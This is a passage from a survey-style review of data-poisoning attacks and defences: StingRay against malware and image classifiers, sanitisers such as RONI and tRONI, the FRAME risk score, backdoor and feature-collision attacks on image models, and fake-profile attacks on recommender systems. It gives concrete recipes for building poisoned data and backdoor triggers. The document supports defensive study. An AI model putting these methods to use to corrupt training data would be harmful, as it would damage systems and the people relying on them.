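Suciu and colleagues then restricted the attacker's knowledge and control in attacks on the malware detector and the image classifier. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked on both the surrogate and the victim, because the attacker would go ahead only if it worked on the surrogate first.

| Restriction | Success on Android malware | Success on images |
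|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% |
| Features | 3% with a fifth of them known, 12% with three-fifths | 63–71% |
| Algorithm | 33–35% | 65–67% |
| Instances | 21–29% | 62–69% |
| Leverage | 32% | 70–78% |

The performance ratio stayed at 0.99 for malware and around 0.95 to 0.97 for images, so weaker attackers, though less successful, were no easier to notice from a drop in performance.

Keeping features secret had the largest effect on attacks against the malware detector. When the attacker knew three-fifths of the features, the attacker's surrogate model predicted that 77% of attacks would work, but only 12% did. The attacker cannot see this gap in advance and wastes most of the budget. The same restriction cut the success rate of an evasion attack on handwritten digits from 80% to between 3% and 7%.

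Suciu and colleagues name feature secrecy and limited leverage as the most effective restrictions on attacks against the malware detector, but their figures support the claim about leverage less well. The attacker in these tests could change only the features declared in an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components. These are about 40% of all features, yet the attack's success rate was still 32%. That is about the same as when the attacker had the wrong algorithm, and higher than when the attacker had incomplete or different training data. The rate fell to 16% and 12% only when the attacker also had much less training data. The tests on the exploit and breach predictors provide better evidence for limiting leverage.

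On images, no restriction made much difference. Suciu and colleagues report that attackers with limited leverage succeeded more often than the white-box attacker (78% against 70%), perhaps because smaller changes to an image are harder to notice. But each setting had only 100 attacks, so the difference could be due to chance.

The image attacker also had an advantage that the four dimensions don't cover. The victim updated an already trained network on small batches, some of which could consist entirely of poisoned images, whereas in the malware tests the victim trained from scratch on honest and poisoned apps together. This control over batches may partly explain the high success rates on images, so those rates aren't good evidence that secrecy is useless for neural networks in general.

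### Micromodels, RONI and target-aware RONI

Suciu and colleagues tested StingRay against three sanitisation methods. One of these, Micromodels, was originally a defence for network intrusion detectors. It divides the training data into time periods and trains a small model on each. The models vote on every training example, and the defender removes the examples that look suspicious. The method assumes that an attack is short and so corrupts only a few of the models. It also requires reliable dates.

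RONI measures overall accuracy, whereas target-aware RONI (tRONI) starts from a known mistake, such as a malicious app that the detector wrongly passed. The defender draws several small training sets that produce the right answer for that app. The defender then adds each suspect example to each of these sets, retrains, and rejects the example if the answer becomes wrong too often. The defender repeats the process with stricter thresholds to find less harmful examples. Because someone must already have noticed the mistake and know the correct answer, tRONI is more useful for repairing a model after an attack than for preventing one.

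The table shows the share of successful attacks that each defence reversed, with the performance ratio afterwards in brackets.

| System | RONI | tRONI | Micromodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | 0% (0.98) | 15% (0.98) | Rejected all training data |
| Exploits | 0% (0.97) | 40% (0.67) | 0% (0.33) |
| Breaches | Timed out | 20% (0.96) | 55% (0.91) |

The malware results cover only 97 attacks, because RONI timed out on the others. None of the defences was practical for the image classifier. RONI and tRONI would have required training more than 50,000 neural networks for each threshold, and the images had no dates for Micromodels to use.

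RONI's failure is consistent with its results against the focused attack on spam filters. tRONI looks for harm to the target, but on each system it reversed fewer than half of the attacks. It tests training examples one at a time, while StingRay spreads the harm across many examples that do little individually. The defender therefore needed to know how the attacker would distribute the harm, which FAIL treats as a defence constraint, as well as the attacker's goal.

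tRONI did best on the exploit predictor, where attacks used only seven poisoned examples on average and the attacker controlled few features. Each example had to do more of the work, which made it easier to detect. Limited leverage can thus help a sanitiser as well as reduce the attacker's chance of success. However, tRONI also removed so much honest data that the predictor lost a third of its performance. Micromodels worked best on the breach predictor, whose features include records over time.

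### FRAME: scoring the risk to a particular system

FAIL helps researchers decide what to vary in an experiment, but a company needs to know which attacks to worry about. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) proposes a way to score them. Someone who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about it and one specific attacker, such as a customer or an employee. FRAME's table lists 78 kinds of attack and shows which of 18 conditions each depends on and what harms it can cause. The score combines this information with success rates from published experiments.

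Shapira and colleagues call FRAME the first comprehensive framework of its kind, though *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real-world, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2023) had already extended a program that maps possible attack routes through a network so that it also covers machine-learning components.

One row of the table is the "black-box transferable clean-label attack (using surrogate data)". The attacker designs the poisoned examples on a surrogate and aims to degrade the system's output in general. The row depends on eight conditions:

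- how easily the attacker can get data into the training set
- how thoroughly the company checks that data
- how much the company designs features by hand
- how often it retrains the model
- whether it retrains from scratch or adjusts the existing model
- whether it evaluates the model while in use
- how easily the attacker can find similar data
- how much the attacker knows about the model

Each condition $f$ gets a score $s_f$ from 0 to 1, where higher values favour the attacker. For an attack with only a digital form, the calculation is essentially

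$$F=\prod_f s_f,\qquad \hat F=\frac{\log F-m}{M-m},\qquad S=10\,\hat F\,p\,I,$$

where $m$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest values of $\log F$ among all the attacks on that system, $p$ is the published success rate, and $I$ is the impact. For this attack, $I$ combines three harms: wrong outputs for all inputs, slower operation and costlier training. If their severities are $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, a suitable formula is $I=1-(1-h_1)(1-h_2)(1-h_3)$. The paper prints the formula without the initial "1 −", which would make the impact fall as the harms got worse, the opposite of what the text describes.

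The companies' answers are confidential, so the following figures are invented. If all eight conditions score 0.8, then $F=0.168$. If the hardest attack on the system has $F=0.001$ and the easiest has $F=0.5$, then $\hat F=0.82$. With a success rate of 0.6 and severities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the impact is 0.91 and the final score is 4.5 out of 10. If the company then checks its training data much more carefully, and the score for this condition drops from 0.8 to 0.2, $F$ falls by three-quarters. Because of the logarithm, the final score falls only to 3.3.

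In the evaluation, this attack scored 6.414 for a system that directs mobile network traffic, where it came second on the list of threats. It scored 4.694 for a system that ranks product photographs and 3.655 for one that judges whether products match a search, and came third on both lists. The scores are not strictly comparable between systems, because $m$ and $M$ depend on the other attacks in each list.

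Shapira and colleagues tested the rankings on six real systems. Developers and researchers who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire and generally agreed that the top five attacks were the most serious. Three specialists in attacks on machine learning also discussed the results and rated the rankings' accuracy 9 out of 10 on average. However, everyone saw FRAME's answers before judging them, and nobody carried out the attacks. A stronger test would have the specialists rank the threats before seeing the scores. The success rates are also uncertain because a language model extracted them from papers, with an average accuracy of 0.8 in a manual check of 50 records.

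FRAME covers some conditions that FAIL leaves out, such as how often a company retrains its model. But for features, it covers only how much the company designs them by hand. It leaves out which features the attacker can read or change, even though hiding features had the largest effect on StingRay's success against malware detection.

### The cost of finer distinctions

The drawback of more dimensions is that there are more cases to test. Three levels on each of FAIL's four dimensions give 81 possible attackers. FRAME's table already has 53 rows for data poisoning alone, 14 of them for targeted attacks without a trigger. Published experiments can't fill every row. When no experiment closely matches a row, FRAME uses results from less similar attacks and gives them less weight, so a more detailed table can rest on weaker evidence.

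However, coarse categories can hide large differences. In the malware tests, every attacker with partial knowledge would count as "grey-box", though their success rates ranged from 3% to 35%. A company that tested its defences only against an attacker with the wrong algorithm would greatly underestimate the value of keeping its features secret.

Testing one dimension at a time reduces the 81 cases to nine, but may miss combinations that matter. In the malware results, success fell from 50% to 27% when the attacker had only 8,514 training apps, and to 32% when the attacker had limited leverage. If the two restrictions reduced success independently, the success rate under both would be about 17%, and the measured rate was 16%. Separate tests would therefore have predicted the combined result well, though this is only one pair of restrictions on one system.

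A defender can also leave out attacks that are impossible in the system being tested. For example, someone attacking the exploit predictor through Twitter cannot edit the vulnerability databases, so tests can treat the features from those databases as fixed.

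## Image classifiers: attack classes, defence groups and a shared benchmark

Most poisoning experiments use image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A detailed taxonomy is therefore more likely here than elsewhere to have evidence for each entry. Cinà and colleagues sorted about 45 attacks and more than 70 defences from this field, and recorded which defences researchers had tried against which attacks.

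### Goals, knowledge and training settings

The classification describes an attacker by goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. It separates targeted from indiscriminate attacks, and also records whether the attacker wants one particular wrong class or would accept any. Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the training data, the model and the inputs that the victim will later classify. Cinà and colleagues found that earlier work had not stated whether the attacker knows those inputs, although some targeted attacks depend on it. For example, an attacker can design the poison around a photograph they already have, but they can't know in advance exactly what a roadside camera will record.

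Capability covers how much data the attacker can change, how far each image can change, and how the victim trains the model. A neural network for images has a feature extractor, which turns pixels into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer, which chooses a class from those features. There are three training settings:

- **Training from scratch:** the victim collects untrusted images and trains the whole network from random starting values.
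- **Fine-tuning:** the victim downloads an extractor that someone else has trained, leaves it fixed, and trains only the final layer on untrusted images.
- **Outsourced training:** the victim sends data to another party, who trains the model and returns it. Here the attacker is the trainer.

A victim who outsources training can check the model's accuracy before accepting it, and would reject one ruined by an indiscriminate attack. Sponge poisoning can pass this check because it makes a model slow instead of inaccurate. A backdoor also passes because accuracy on ordinary images stays high, and the victim never learns what data the attacker used.

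### Label flipping

The simplest indiscriminate attack changes only the training images' labels. Training then shifts the boundaries between classes to fit the wrong labels, so the model misclassifies clean images near those boundaries.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, used 8,000 training images each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing. They gave a random wrong label to 5%, 10% or 20% of the images. With 20% of the labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression on the digits fell from 90% to 83%. A random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, lost less than one percentage point.

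The random forest's result is weak evidence of how it would perform against a more careful attacker. Cinà and colleagues cite work showing that random flips can do much less damage than well-chosen ones. Each result also comes from a single random selection of images, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

Cinà and colleagues consider it an open question whether an attacker who controls a small share of the training data could use an indiscriminate attack to seriously reduce a deep neural network's accuracy. The known attacks that keep the labels correct require slight changes to almost the whole training set, which few attackers could arrange.

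### Feature collision

Feature collision is a targeted, clean-label attack on fine-tuning. Suppose the attacker wants the victim's model to classify a particular photograph $z$ of an aeroplane as a frog. The attacker takes an ordinary picture $x$ of a frog and looks for a small change $\delta$ that gives it almost the same features as the aeroplane:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \phi(x+\delta)-\phi(z)\rVert^2 \quad\text{with every } |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon.$$

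Here $\phi$ is the feature extractor, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any colour value in the image may change. The altered picture still looks like a frog, so an honest annotator labels it "frog". To fit that label, the victim's final layer must assign "frog" to the point in feature space that the aeroplane occupies. If the decision boundary moves to allow this, the model classifies the aeroplane as a frog too.

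This works because small changes to pixels can produce large changes in a deep network's features. The attacker also avoids the two-level optimisation problem, because designing the poison doesn't require retraining the victim's model. However, the attacker needs to know $\phi$, and $\phi$ has to stay fixed. If the victim trains from scratch, the altered frog and the aeroplane no longer collide in the new extractor's feature space.

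Two later attacks, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope, depend less on one exact feature extractor. They surround the aeroplane's features with those of several poisoned frogs. A linear final layer that classifies all the surrounding points as frogs must also classify anything between them as a frog. Bullseye Polytope also puts the aeroplane near the centre, which leaves more room for error. Attackers use gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew, against models trained from scratch.

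### Patch triggers

In a simple backdoor attack, the attacker stamps a small pattern on some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. Khan and Abusaqer put a white 3×3-pixel square in the bottom right corner and labelled the images as class 0. To measure success, they stamped the square on test images from the other nine classes and counted how many the model assigned to class 0. The table shows the results, in per cent, with 20% of the training data poisoned.

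| Data and model | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, flipped labels | Accuracy, backdoor | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.1 | 83.0 | 89.8 | 98.8 |
| Digits, linear support vector machine | 84.0 | 79.1 | 82.9 | 99.6 |
| Digits, random forest | 94.8 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 100 |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.0 | 98.7 |
| Clothing, linear support vector machine | 76.7 | 70.7 | 73.4 | 99.4 |
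| Clothing, random forest | 84.6 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 100 |

Even with 5% of the data (400 images) poisoned, the trigger worked at least 97% of the time. The random forest was the most accurate model and the least affected by flipped labels, but it did not resist the backdoor. The square is easy to learn because it looks the same in every poisoned image, and those images all have the same label. A linear model can encode it as large weights on nine pixels, which hardly affects images without the square.

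A person checking the data could spot both the square and the wrong labels. Attackers have developed less obvious triggers, such as a faint pattern blended across the whole image or an everyday feature like sunglasses. The hidden-trigger attack combines a patch with feature collision. Each poisoned image looks normal and keeps its correct label, but its features match those of an image carrying the patch. The attacker reveals the patch only when using the backdoor.

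### Six groups of defence

Cinà and colleagues describe defenders by which of four resources they have: the training data, a separate set of clean examples, control over training, and access to the model's parameters. They divide defences into six groups.

| Group | What the defender does | Attacks in published tests | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data sanitisation | Removes suspect examples before training | Indiscriminate, targeted, backdoor | Training data; for a few methods, clean examples |
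| Robust training | Limits the influence of poisoned examples during training | Indiscriminate, targeted, backdoor | Training data, control of training and access to parameters; no clean examples |
| Model inspection | Checks a trained model for signs of poisoning | Mainly backdoor; a few targeted | Varies; some methods need clean examples |
| Model sanitisation | Prunes, retrains or fine-tunes a poisoned model | Mainly backdoor; few targeted | Usually the ability to change the model, often with a small clean set |
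| Trigger reconstruction | Searches for a pattern that reliably produces one class | Backdoor | Varies; no change to the training algorithm |
| Test-data sanitisation | Cleans or rejects inputs while the model is in use | Backdoor | Varies; can work when the defender can only query the model |

Some of the gaps follow from how the attacks work. Trigger reconstruction cannot work against an attack that has no trigger, and filtering test inputs cannot stop an indiscriminate attack because the inputs that the model misclassifies are ordinary ones. Other gaps exist only because nobody has tested the defence against that attack. Cinà and colleagues think that some filters for test inputs could also detect targeted attacks, because these make a model behave implausibly around the chosen image.

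The groups overlap. RONI is meant to remove suspect data, but it appears under robust training, presumably because the defender has to retrain the model to judge each example.

The training setting also limits which defences can be used. A customer who outsources training cannot use robust training or be sure that the trainer used the sanitised data. If the trainer offers the model only as an online service, the customer cannot repair it either.

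An entry in this classification records a test of a defence against an attack, which is weaker evidence than a recommendation. Researchers had tested about 50 defences against patch triggers, but only 11 against triggers such as sunglasses and none against clean-label indiscriminate attacks. Only about a sixth of the defences had been tested against more than one kind of trigger. Adaptive attacks on backdoor defences had mostly broken the same few methods, so the strength of the others is uncertain.

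### Four attacks under changed conditions

The success rates in those tests were also hard to compare. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) examined four attacks whose original experiments had little in common. The feature-collision experiment used 50 poisoned images and an old network, AlexNet, and set no firm limit on how much each image could change. The Convex Polytope experiment poisoned five of 500 images and used a more modern network, ResNet-18. The Clean-Label Backdoor experiment used 500 poisoned images and trained the network from scratch, while the hidden-trigger experiment used 800 and fine-tuned the network.

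Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced each experiment as closely as they could, but chose the images and starting models at random. They then changed one condition at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent, mostly from 100 trials.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
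| Modern training methods | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Victim uses ResNet-18 | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Colour values change by at most 8 out of 255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Extractor trained on different data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Attacker does not know the network type | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |
| Victim's copy of the target image is mirrored | 7 | 40 | – | – |

"Modern training methods" means using a common optimiser and randomly cropping and mirroring the training images. For Convex Polytope under this condition, the paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12%. Some cells match the top row because the original experiment already met the condition.

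Feature collision had the highest success rate in its original setting and the lowest against ResNet-18. Much of its success also came from large changes to the images. One altered cat was unrecognisable, so the attack was hardly clean-label, and limiting the changes reduced success to 7%. The last row shows how much the attack depends on knowing the test input. Mirroring the target defeated most feature-collision attacks, and a real object would vary in many other ways between photographs.

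The percentage of training data poisoned, the usual measure of an attack's budget, is also not enough on its own to compare attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1% and increased the size of the training set. With five poisoned images out of 500, Convex Polytope succeeded every time and Clean-Label Backdoor 6% of the time. With 500 out of 50,000, Convex Polytope's success rate fell to 26% and Clean-Label Backdoor's rose to 92%.

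### A common test

To allow fair comparisons, Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark with fixed conditions:

- The images come from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, or TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 in 200 classes.
- Every attack faces the same randomly chosen targets and alters images from the same randomly chosen classes.
- No colour value in a poisoned image may change by more than 8 out of 255. Backdoor attackers may use any patch of five by five pixels.
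- In the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning test, the extractor comes from a separate dataset, and the victim trains the final layer on 2,500 images, of which 25 are poisoned.
- When training from scratch, the victim uses the full training set, with 500 poisoned images for CIFAR-10 or 250 for TinyImageNet.

The attacker receives one trained network. The victim uses the same extractor in the white-box fine-tuning test and other types of network in the black-box test. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

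| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, black-box fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, white-box fine-tuning | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26 | – | 32 |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 3 | 0 |
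| Hidden trigger | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0 |

The paper's appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 fine-tuning rates for four of the attacks, but Bullseye Polytope ranks first in the white-box test in both versions. Bullseye Polytope did poorly when the victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, where only Witches' Brew succeeded in more than 3% of trials. Feature collision and Convex Polytope swapped ranks between the two datasets.

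The ranking of Convex Polytope and feature collision also depended on the number of poisoned images. In the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning test, Convex Polytope had the higher success rate with 25 poisoned images (33% against 22%), but feature collision did with 250 (93% against 49%). The black-box rates are low partly because the attacker used only one surrogate network. When the feature-collision attacker designed 250 poisoned images against several networks at once, black-box success rose from 17% to 69%.

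An attacker would find it difficult to control 250 out of 2,500 images, though. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and found that the largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, an attacker who controlled a tenth of one class would control only 0.01% of the data.

The two backdoor attacks never succeeded more than 10% of the time in this benchmark, while the white square used by Khan and Abusaqer worked at least 97% of the time. These rates can't be used to rank the attacks, because a fair ranking requires the same threat model and the same victim model. The white square was easy to see, came with wrong labels and appeared in at least 5% of the training images. The benchmark's attackers had to keep the labels correct and the changes faint, and could poison no more than 1% of the images.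 The two studies also attacked different models.

### Easy and hard targets

The 2021 success rates are now mainly of historical interest. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded in 45% of the original benchmark's trials. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) followed the benchmark's procedure, with the same number of poisoned images and the same limit on changes, and measured 75%. They ran only 20 trials, but chance would not easily explain the difference, so training details still matter even when the main conditions match.

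Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used the same attack code and found that success varied widely between targets. They took 100 pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with 1% of the training data poisoned. Gradient matching succeeded 79% of the time on average. It succeeded in every trial for 59% of the combinations of picture and wrong class, and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17% of them.

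Xu and colleagues predict which images are hard to attack by measuring how often clean models classify them correctly during training. They train models from different random starts and check after each pass through the data whether the model gives the target image its true class. The image's score, called "ergodic prediction accuracy", is the fraction of these checks, across all models and passes, that are correct. On CIFAR-10, they used 100 models and 40 passes. The attack succeeded 47% of the time for the 50 aeroplane images with the highest scores, compared with 94% for the 50 with the lowest.

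Some of the low-scoring images hardly need an attack, since the clean model already gave the wrong class in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class. The measure was also less informative away from the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching and −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. On TinyImageNet, it did not reliably separate easy from hard targets.

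The gap in success rates between high-scoring and low-scoring images depends on the attacker's budget. For pictures of dogs, a 1% budget gave success rates of 96% on high-scoring images and 99% on low-scoring ones. At 0.1%, the rates were 26% and 66%. Testing only with a large budget can therefore hide differences that would matter to an attacker with a smaller one.

Xu and colleagues recommend judging attacks by their success on the images that are hardest to attack, and giving extra protection to the easiest. Which images matter in practice depends on whether the attacker needs one particular photograph misclassified, however difficult that is, or would accept any aeroplane and can choose an easy one.

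### Comparing defences

A defence can stop an attack by deleting so much data that the model becomes much less useful. Han and colleagues therefore report how many images each defence removed as well as how often the attack still worked. They also group defences by the trusted information they need. Deep k-NN relies on the labels being correct, and removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. EPIC needs no trusted information, and removes images that affect training in unusual ways. Other defences need a set of images verified as clean.

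That last assumption can be dangerous. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. In the same study, a single poisoned image in a supposedly clean set of 100 made one detector perform worse than a random baseline.

Their own method, SAGE, uses a few images verified as clean and a few verified as poisoned. A feature extractor trained on other data measures the similarity $s_{ij}$ between each unverified image $i$ and each verified image $j$. With $g_j=1$ for a poisoned image and $0$ for a clean one, the score is

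$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}.$$

Each image's score is a weighted vote among the verified images, and a larger $\tau$ gives more weight to the most similar ones. The defender removes an image if its score is at least 0.5. The main tests used 20 verified clean images, two from each class, and two verified poisoned images.

The next table shows the results against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images and changes of up to 16 out of 255.

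| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Images removed | Poisoned images among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 94.9% | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE | 5% | 89.9% | 897 | 480 |
| EPIC | 5% | 87.9% | 20,174 | 60 |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 90.1% | 225 | 39 |
| Meta-Sift | 40% | 89.5% | 1,000 | 51 |

SAGE and EPIC have the same success rate in the second column, but EPIC discarded 40% of the training data and left most of the poison in place. Deep k-NN removed less than 0.5% of the images, which should hardly affect accuracy, yet accuracy fell by almost five points. The models with and without defences may therefore have differed in some other part of their training, which could also explain some of the drop in attack success.

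Han and colleagues also tested defences against four clean-label backdoors, each poisoning 1% of the training set. Narcissus searches for an effective trigger. The three Wicked attacks use a fixed trigger and choose the images where it will have the most effect. The table shows attack success rates as percentages, with accuracy on clean images in brackets.

| Defence | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG |
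|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 (95) | 90 (95) | 94 (95) | 94 (95) |
| Activation Clustering | 4 (90) | 89 (95) | 94 (94) | 94 (94) |
| Confusion Training | 10 (91) | 81 (95) | 57 (94) | 76 (95) |
| FLARE | 5 (54) | 7 (55) | 10 (46) | 7 (49) |
| SAGE | 13 (93) | 27 (95) | 46 (95) | 34 (94) |

Activation Clustering, which looks for a separate cluster within each class, was the most effective defence against Narcissus but almost useless against the three Wicked attacks, although all four are clean-label backdoors with the same budget. The Wicked attacks succeeded least often against FLARE, but the resulting classifier was wrong about half the time.

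SAGE did best overall if accuracy also counts, but its inventors ran the comparison, and it used information that the other defences did not. A fair ranking requires the same assumptions about the defender, as well as the attacker, for every defence. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could make poisoned images less similar to the verified poisoned ones, or more similar to the clean ones. Like tRONI, which starts from a known mistake, SAGE is most useful to a defender who has already discovered part of an attack.

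## Fake profiles in recommender systems and the features that detect them

A recommender system learns from opinions, which have no correct label, so a defender has to judge contributors by the pattern of their ratings. A fake profile is an account that an attacker opens, together with its ratings. Older papers call the use of fake profiles shilling or profile injection. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, mention an early case from 2002, when Amazon looked into a complaint and found that malicious users had caused its recommender to suggest an unrelated book alongside a Christian classic.

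### Collaborative filtering

Most of these attacks target collaborative filtering, which recommends items to a user from the recorded behaviour of other users. The simplest methods look for neighbours. To predict how user $u$ would rate item $i$, a user-based system finds people who have rated $i$ and whose other ratings correlate most closely with $u$'s. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, used up to 20 neighbours and this formula:

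$$p_{u,i}=\bar r_u+\frac{\sum_{v} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v}|w_{u,v}|}.$$

Here $r_{v,i}$ is neighbour $v$'s rating of the item, $\bar r_u$ and $\bar r_v$ are the two users' average ratings, and $w_{u,v}$ is the correlation between the two users' ratings. Subtracting $\bar r_v$ corrects for people who rate everything generously. It also makes a neighbour's influence depend on how far the rating is from that neighbour's average, which some attacks exploit.

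*Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, 2006) gives a simplified example with a single neighbour. Of seven honest users, the one most similar to Alice has a correlation of 0.94 with her and rated a book 2 out of 5, so the system predicts that she would dislike it. The book's author then adds three fake profiles. One of them happens to correlate perfectly with Alice's ratings and gives the book 5, so the prediction becomes 5.

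An item-based system compares items instead of people. It predicts $u$'s rating of $i$ from $u$'s own ratings of similar items $j$:

$$p_{u,i}=\frac{\sum_{j} s_{i,j}\,r_{u,j}}{\sum_{j}|s_{i,j}|},$$

where $s_{i,j}$ measures how similarly people have rated the two items. A fake profile can't become anyone's neighbour in this system. It can only shift the similarities, which also depend on everyone else who rated both items.

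Matrix factorisation replaces neighbours with a trained model. It gives each user a short list of numbers $a_u$ and each item a list $b_i$ of the same length, and predicts a rating by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training chooses the lists to minimise the squared error on the known ratings, usually with a penalty on large values:

$$\min_{a,b}\ \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{rated}} (r_{u,i}-a_u\cdot b_i)^2 .$$

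Nguyen and colleagues explain that the method assumes a few hidden factors can account for users' past behaviour. Fake ratings of an item distort its list $b_i$, and this distorts the predictions for every user.

### The parts of a fake profile

Williams divides a fake profile into four parts:

- The target item is the one the attacker wants to promote or demote. It usually gets the highest or lowest possible rating.
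- Selected items are ones the attacker picks for a purpose, such as films that the intended audience loves. Some attacks have none.
- Filler items are usually a random choice. They make the profile resemble those of real users.
- Unrated items are all the others.

Attackers use push attacks to get a target recommended more often and nuke attacks to get it recommended less often. Both are targeted attacks. Lam and Riedl also describe an attacker who wants to ruin a competitor's recommendations in general, which would be an availability attack, but the early experiments concentrated on pushing and nuking.

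The attack budget has two parts. Attack size is the number of fake profiles, often given as a percentage of the number of honest users, and profile size is the number of ratings in each fake profile. Adding profiles is usually harder for the attacker than lengthening them, because a site can require a person to complete each registration. However, a very long profile is conspicuous, because few honest users rate more than a small fraction of a large catalogue.

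### Five hand-designed attacks

The following attacks differ in how the attacker fills in the profile.

| Attack | Usual aim | Selected items | Filler ratings | Target rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Push or nuke | None | Random, around the mean of all ratings | Highest or lowest |
| Average | Push or nuke | None | Random, around each item's own mean | Highest or lowest |
| Bandwagon | Push | Very popular items, with the highest rating | Random, around the mean of all ratings | Highest |
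| Segment | Push | Items a chosen audience likes, with the highest rating | Lowest | Highest |
| Love/hate | Nuke | None | Highest | Lowest |

The random attack requires only the overall mean rating, which an outsider can estimate from a sample of ratings. The average attack requires the mean rating of every filler item. Many sites publish these means, and Williams found that the attack worked best when the fillers covered only 3% of the catalogue, which is about 50 means for the 1,682 films in his data. The random attack worked best at 6%, so each profile needed twice as many filler ratings as in the average attack.

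The bandwagon attack does not require knowing the mean rating of each item. Many users have rated the same few bestsellers, so a fake profile that gives them high ratings has a good chance of resembling any given user's profile. The attacker can identify these items from sales charts, without access to the system. In Williams's experiments, the bestsellers included *Star Wars* and *Titanic*.

The segment attacker has to know what a particular audience likes. Someone selling a children's fantasy novel would give top ratings to the Harry Potter books and to the novel, and the lowest rating to the filler items. This wastes less effort on people who would never buy the book and produces fewer absurd recommendations that might lead customers to complain. The love/hate attacker needs to know only the rating scale.

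The user-based formula helps to explain why the last two attacks work. If the mean rating is 3.6, an average-attack profile that gives its target 5 is rating it about 1.4 points above the profile's own average. A segment profile that gives 50 fillers 1, and five selected items and the target 5, has an average of 1.4, so its target rating is 3.6 points above its average. A love/hate profile rates its target almost four points below its average. A segment or love/hate profile therefore moves the prediction further than an average-attack profile does, if it gets into the neighbourhood.

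### Measured effects

Lam and Riedl tested the random and average attacks on about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group runs. They attacked 22 films at once with 25, 50 or 100 fake profiles. The table shows the results for 100 profiles. Shifts are in points on the five-point rating scale, and "top 40" is the change in how often the target films appeared among a user's first 40 recommendations.

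| System and attack | Push: shift | Push: top 40 | Nuke: shift | Nuke: top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based, random | +0.83 | +1,649% | −0.76 | −32% |
| User-based, average | +1.30 | +1,918% | −0.96 | −75% |
| Item-based, random | +0.07 | +229% | +0.09 | +333% |
| Item-based, average | +0.47 | +117% | −0.36 | −71% |

Before the attack, users of the user-based system had an average of 0.57 target films in their top 40. The strongest push attack raised that average to about 11. In the item-based system, the average stayed below one after every push attack. The random attack backfired in that system when used as a nuke attack, and Lam and Riedl could not explain why.

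None of these attacks changed the system's average prediction error by more than 0.023 points, so an operator watching overall accuracy would probably miss them. But each fake profile rated every film, so although 100 profiles were only 1.3% of the users, they added about 340,000 ratings to the original million. Lam and Riedl acknowledge that anyone looking for unusually active users would find the fake profiles.

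The user-based system was most vulnerable to attacks on films with few ratings. New films have few ratings and are also the most profitable to push. One long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people did this, but Lam and Riedl looked for such attacks on the site and found no evidence.

Williams worked with Bamshad Mobasher, Robin Burke and others at DePaul University. The group used shorter profiles and a smaller MovieLens dataset of 100,000 ratings by 943 users, and attacked 50 films one at a time. An attack size of 5%, or about 47 profiles, raised predictions in the user-based system by 1.7 points with the average attack and by slightly over 1.4 with the random attack. At 3% filler size, the 47 average-attack profiles contained about 2,400 ratings, which is a plausible volume of data.

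For nuking, the love/hate attack was the most effective, though it requires the least knowledge. The random attack also did better than the average attack, the reverse of Lam and Riedl's result. The two studies used different profile sizes and numbers of targets, so the ranking of the attacks may depend on how the attacker allocates the attack budget.

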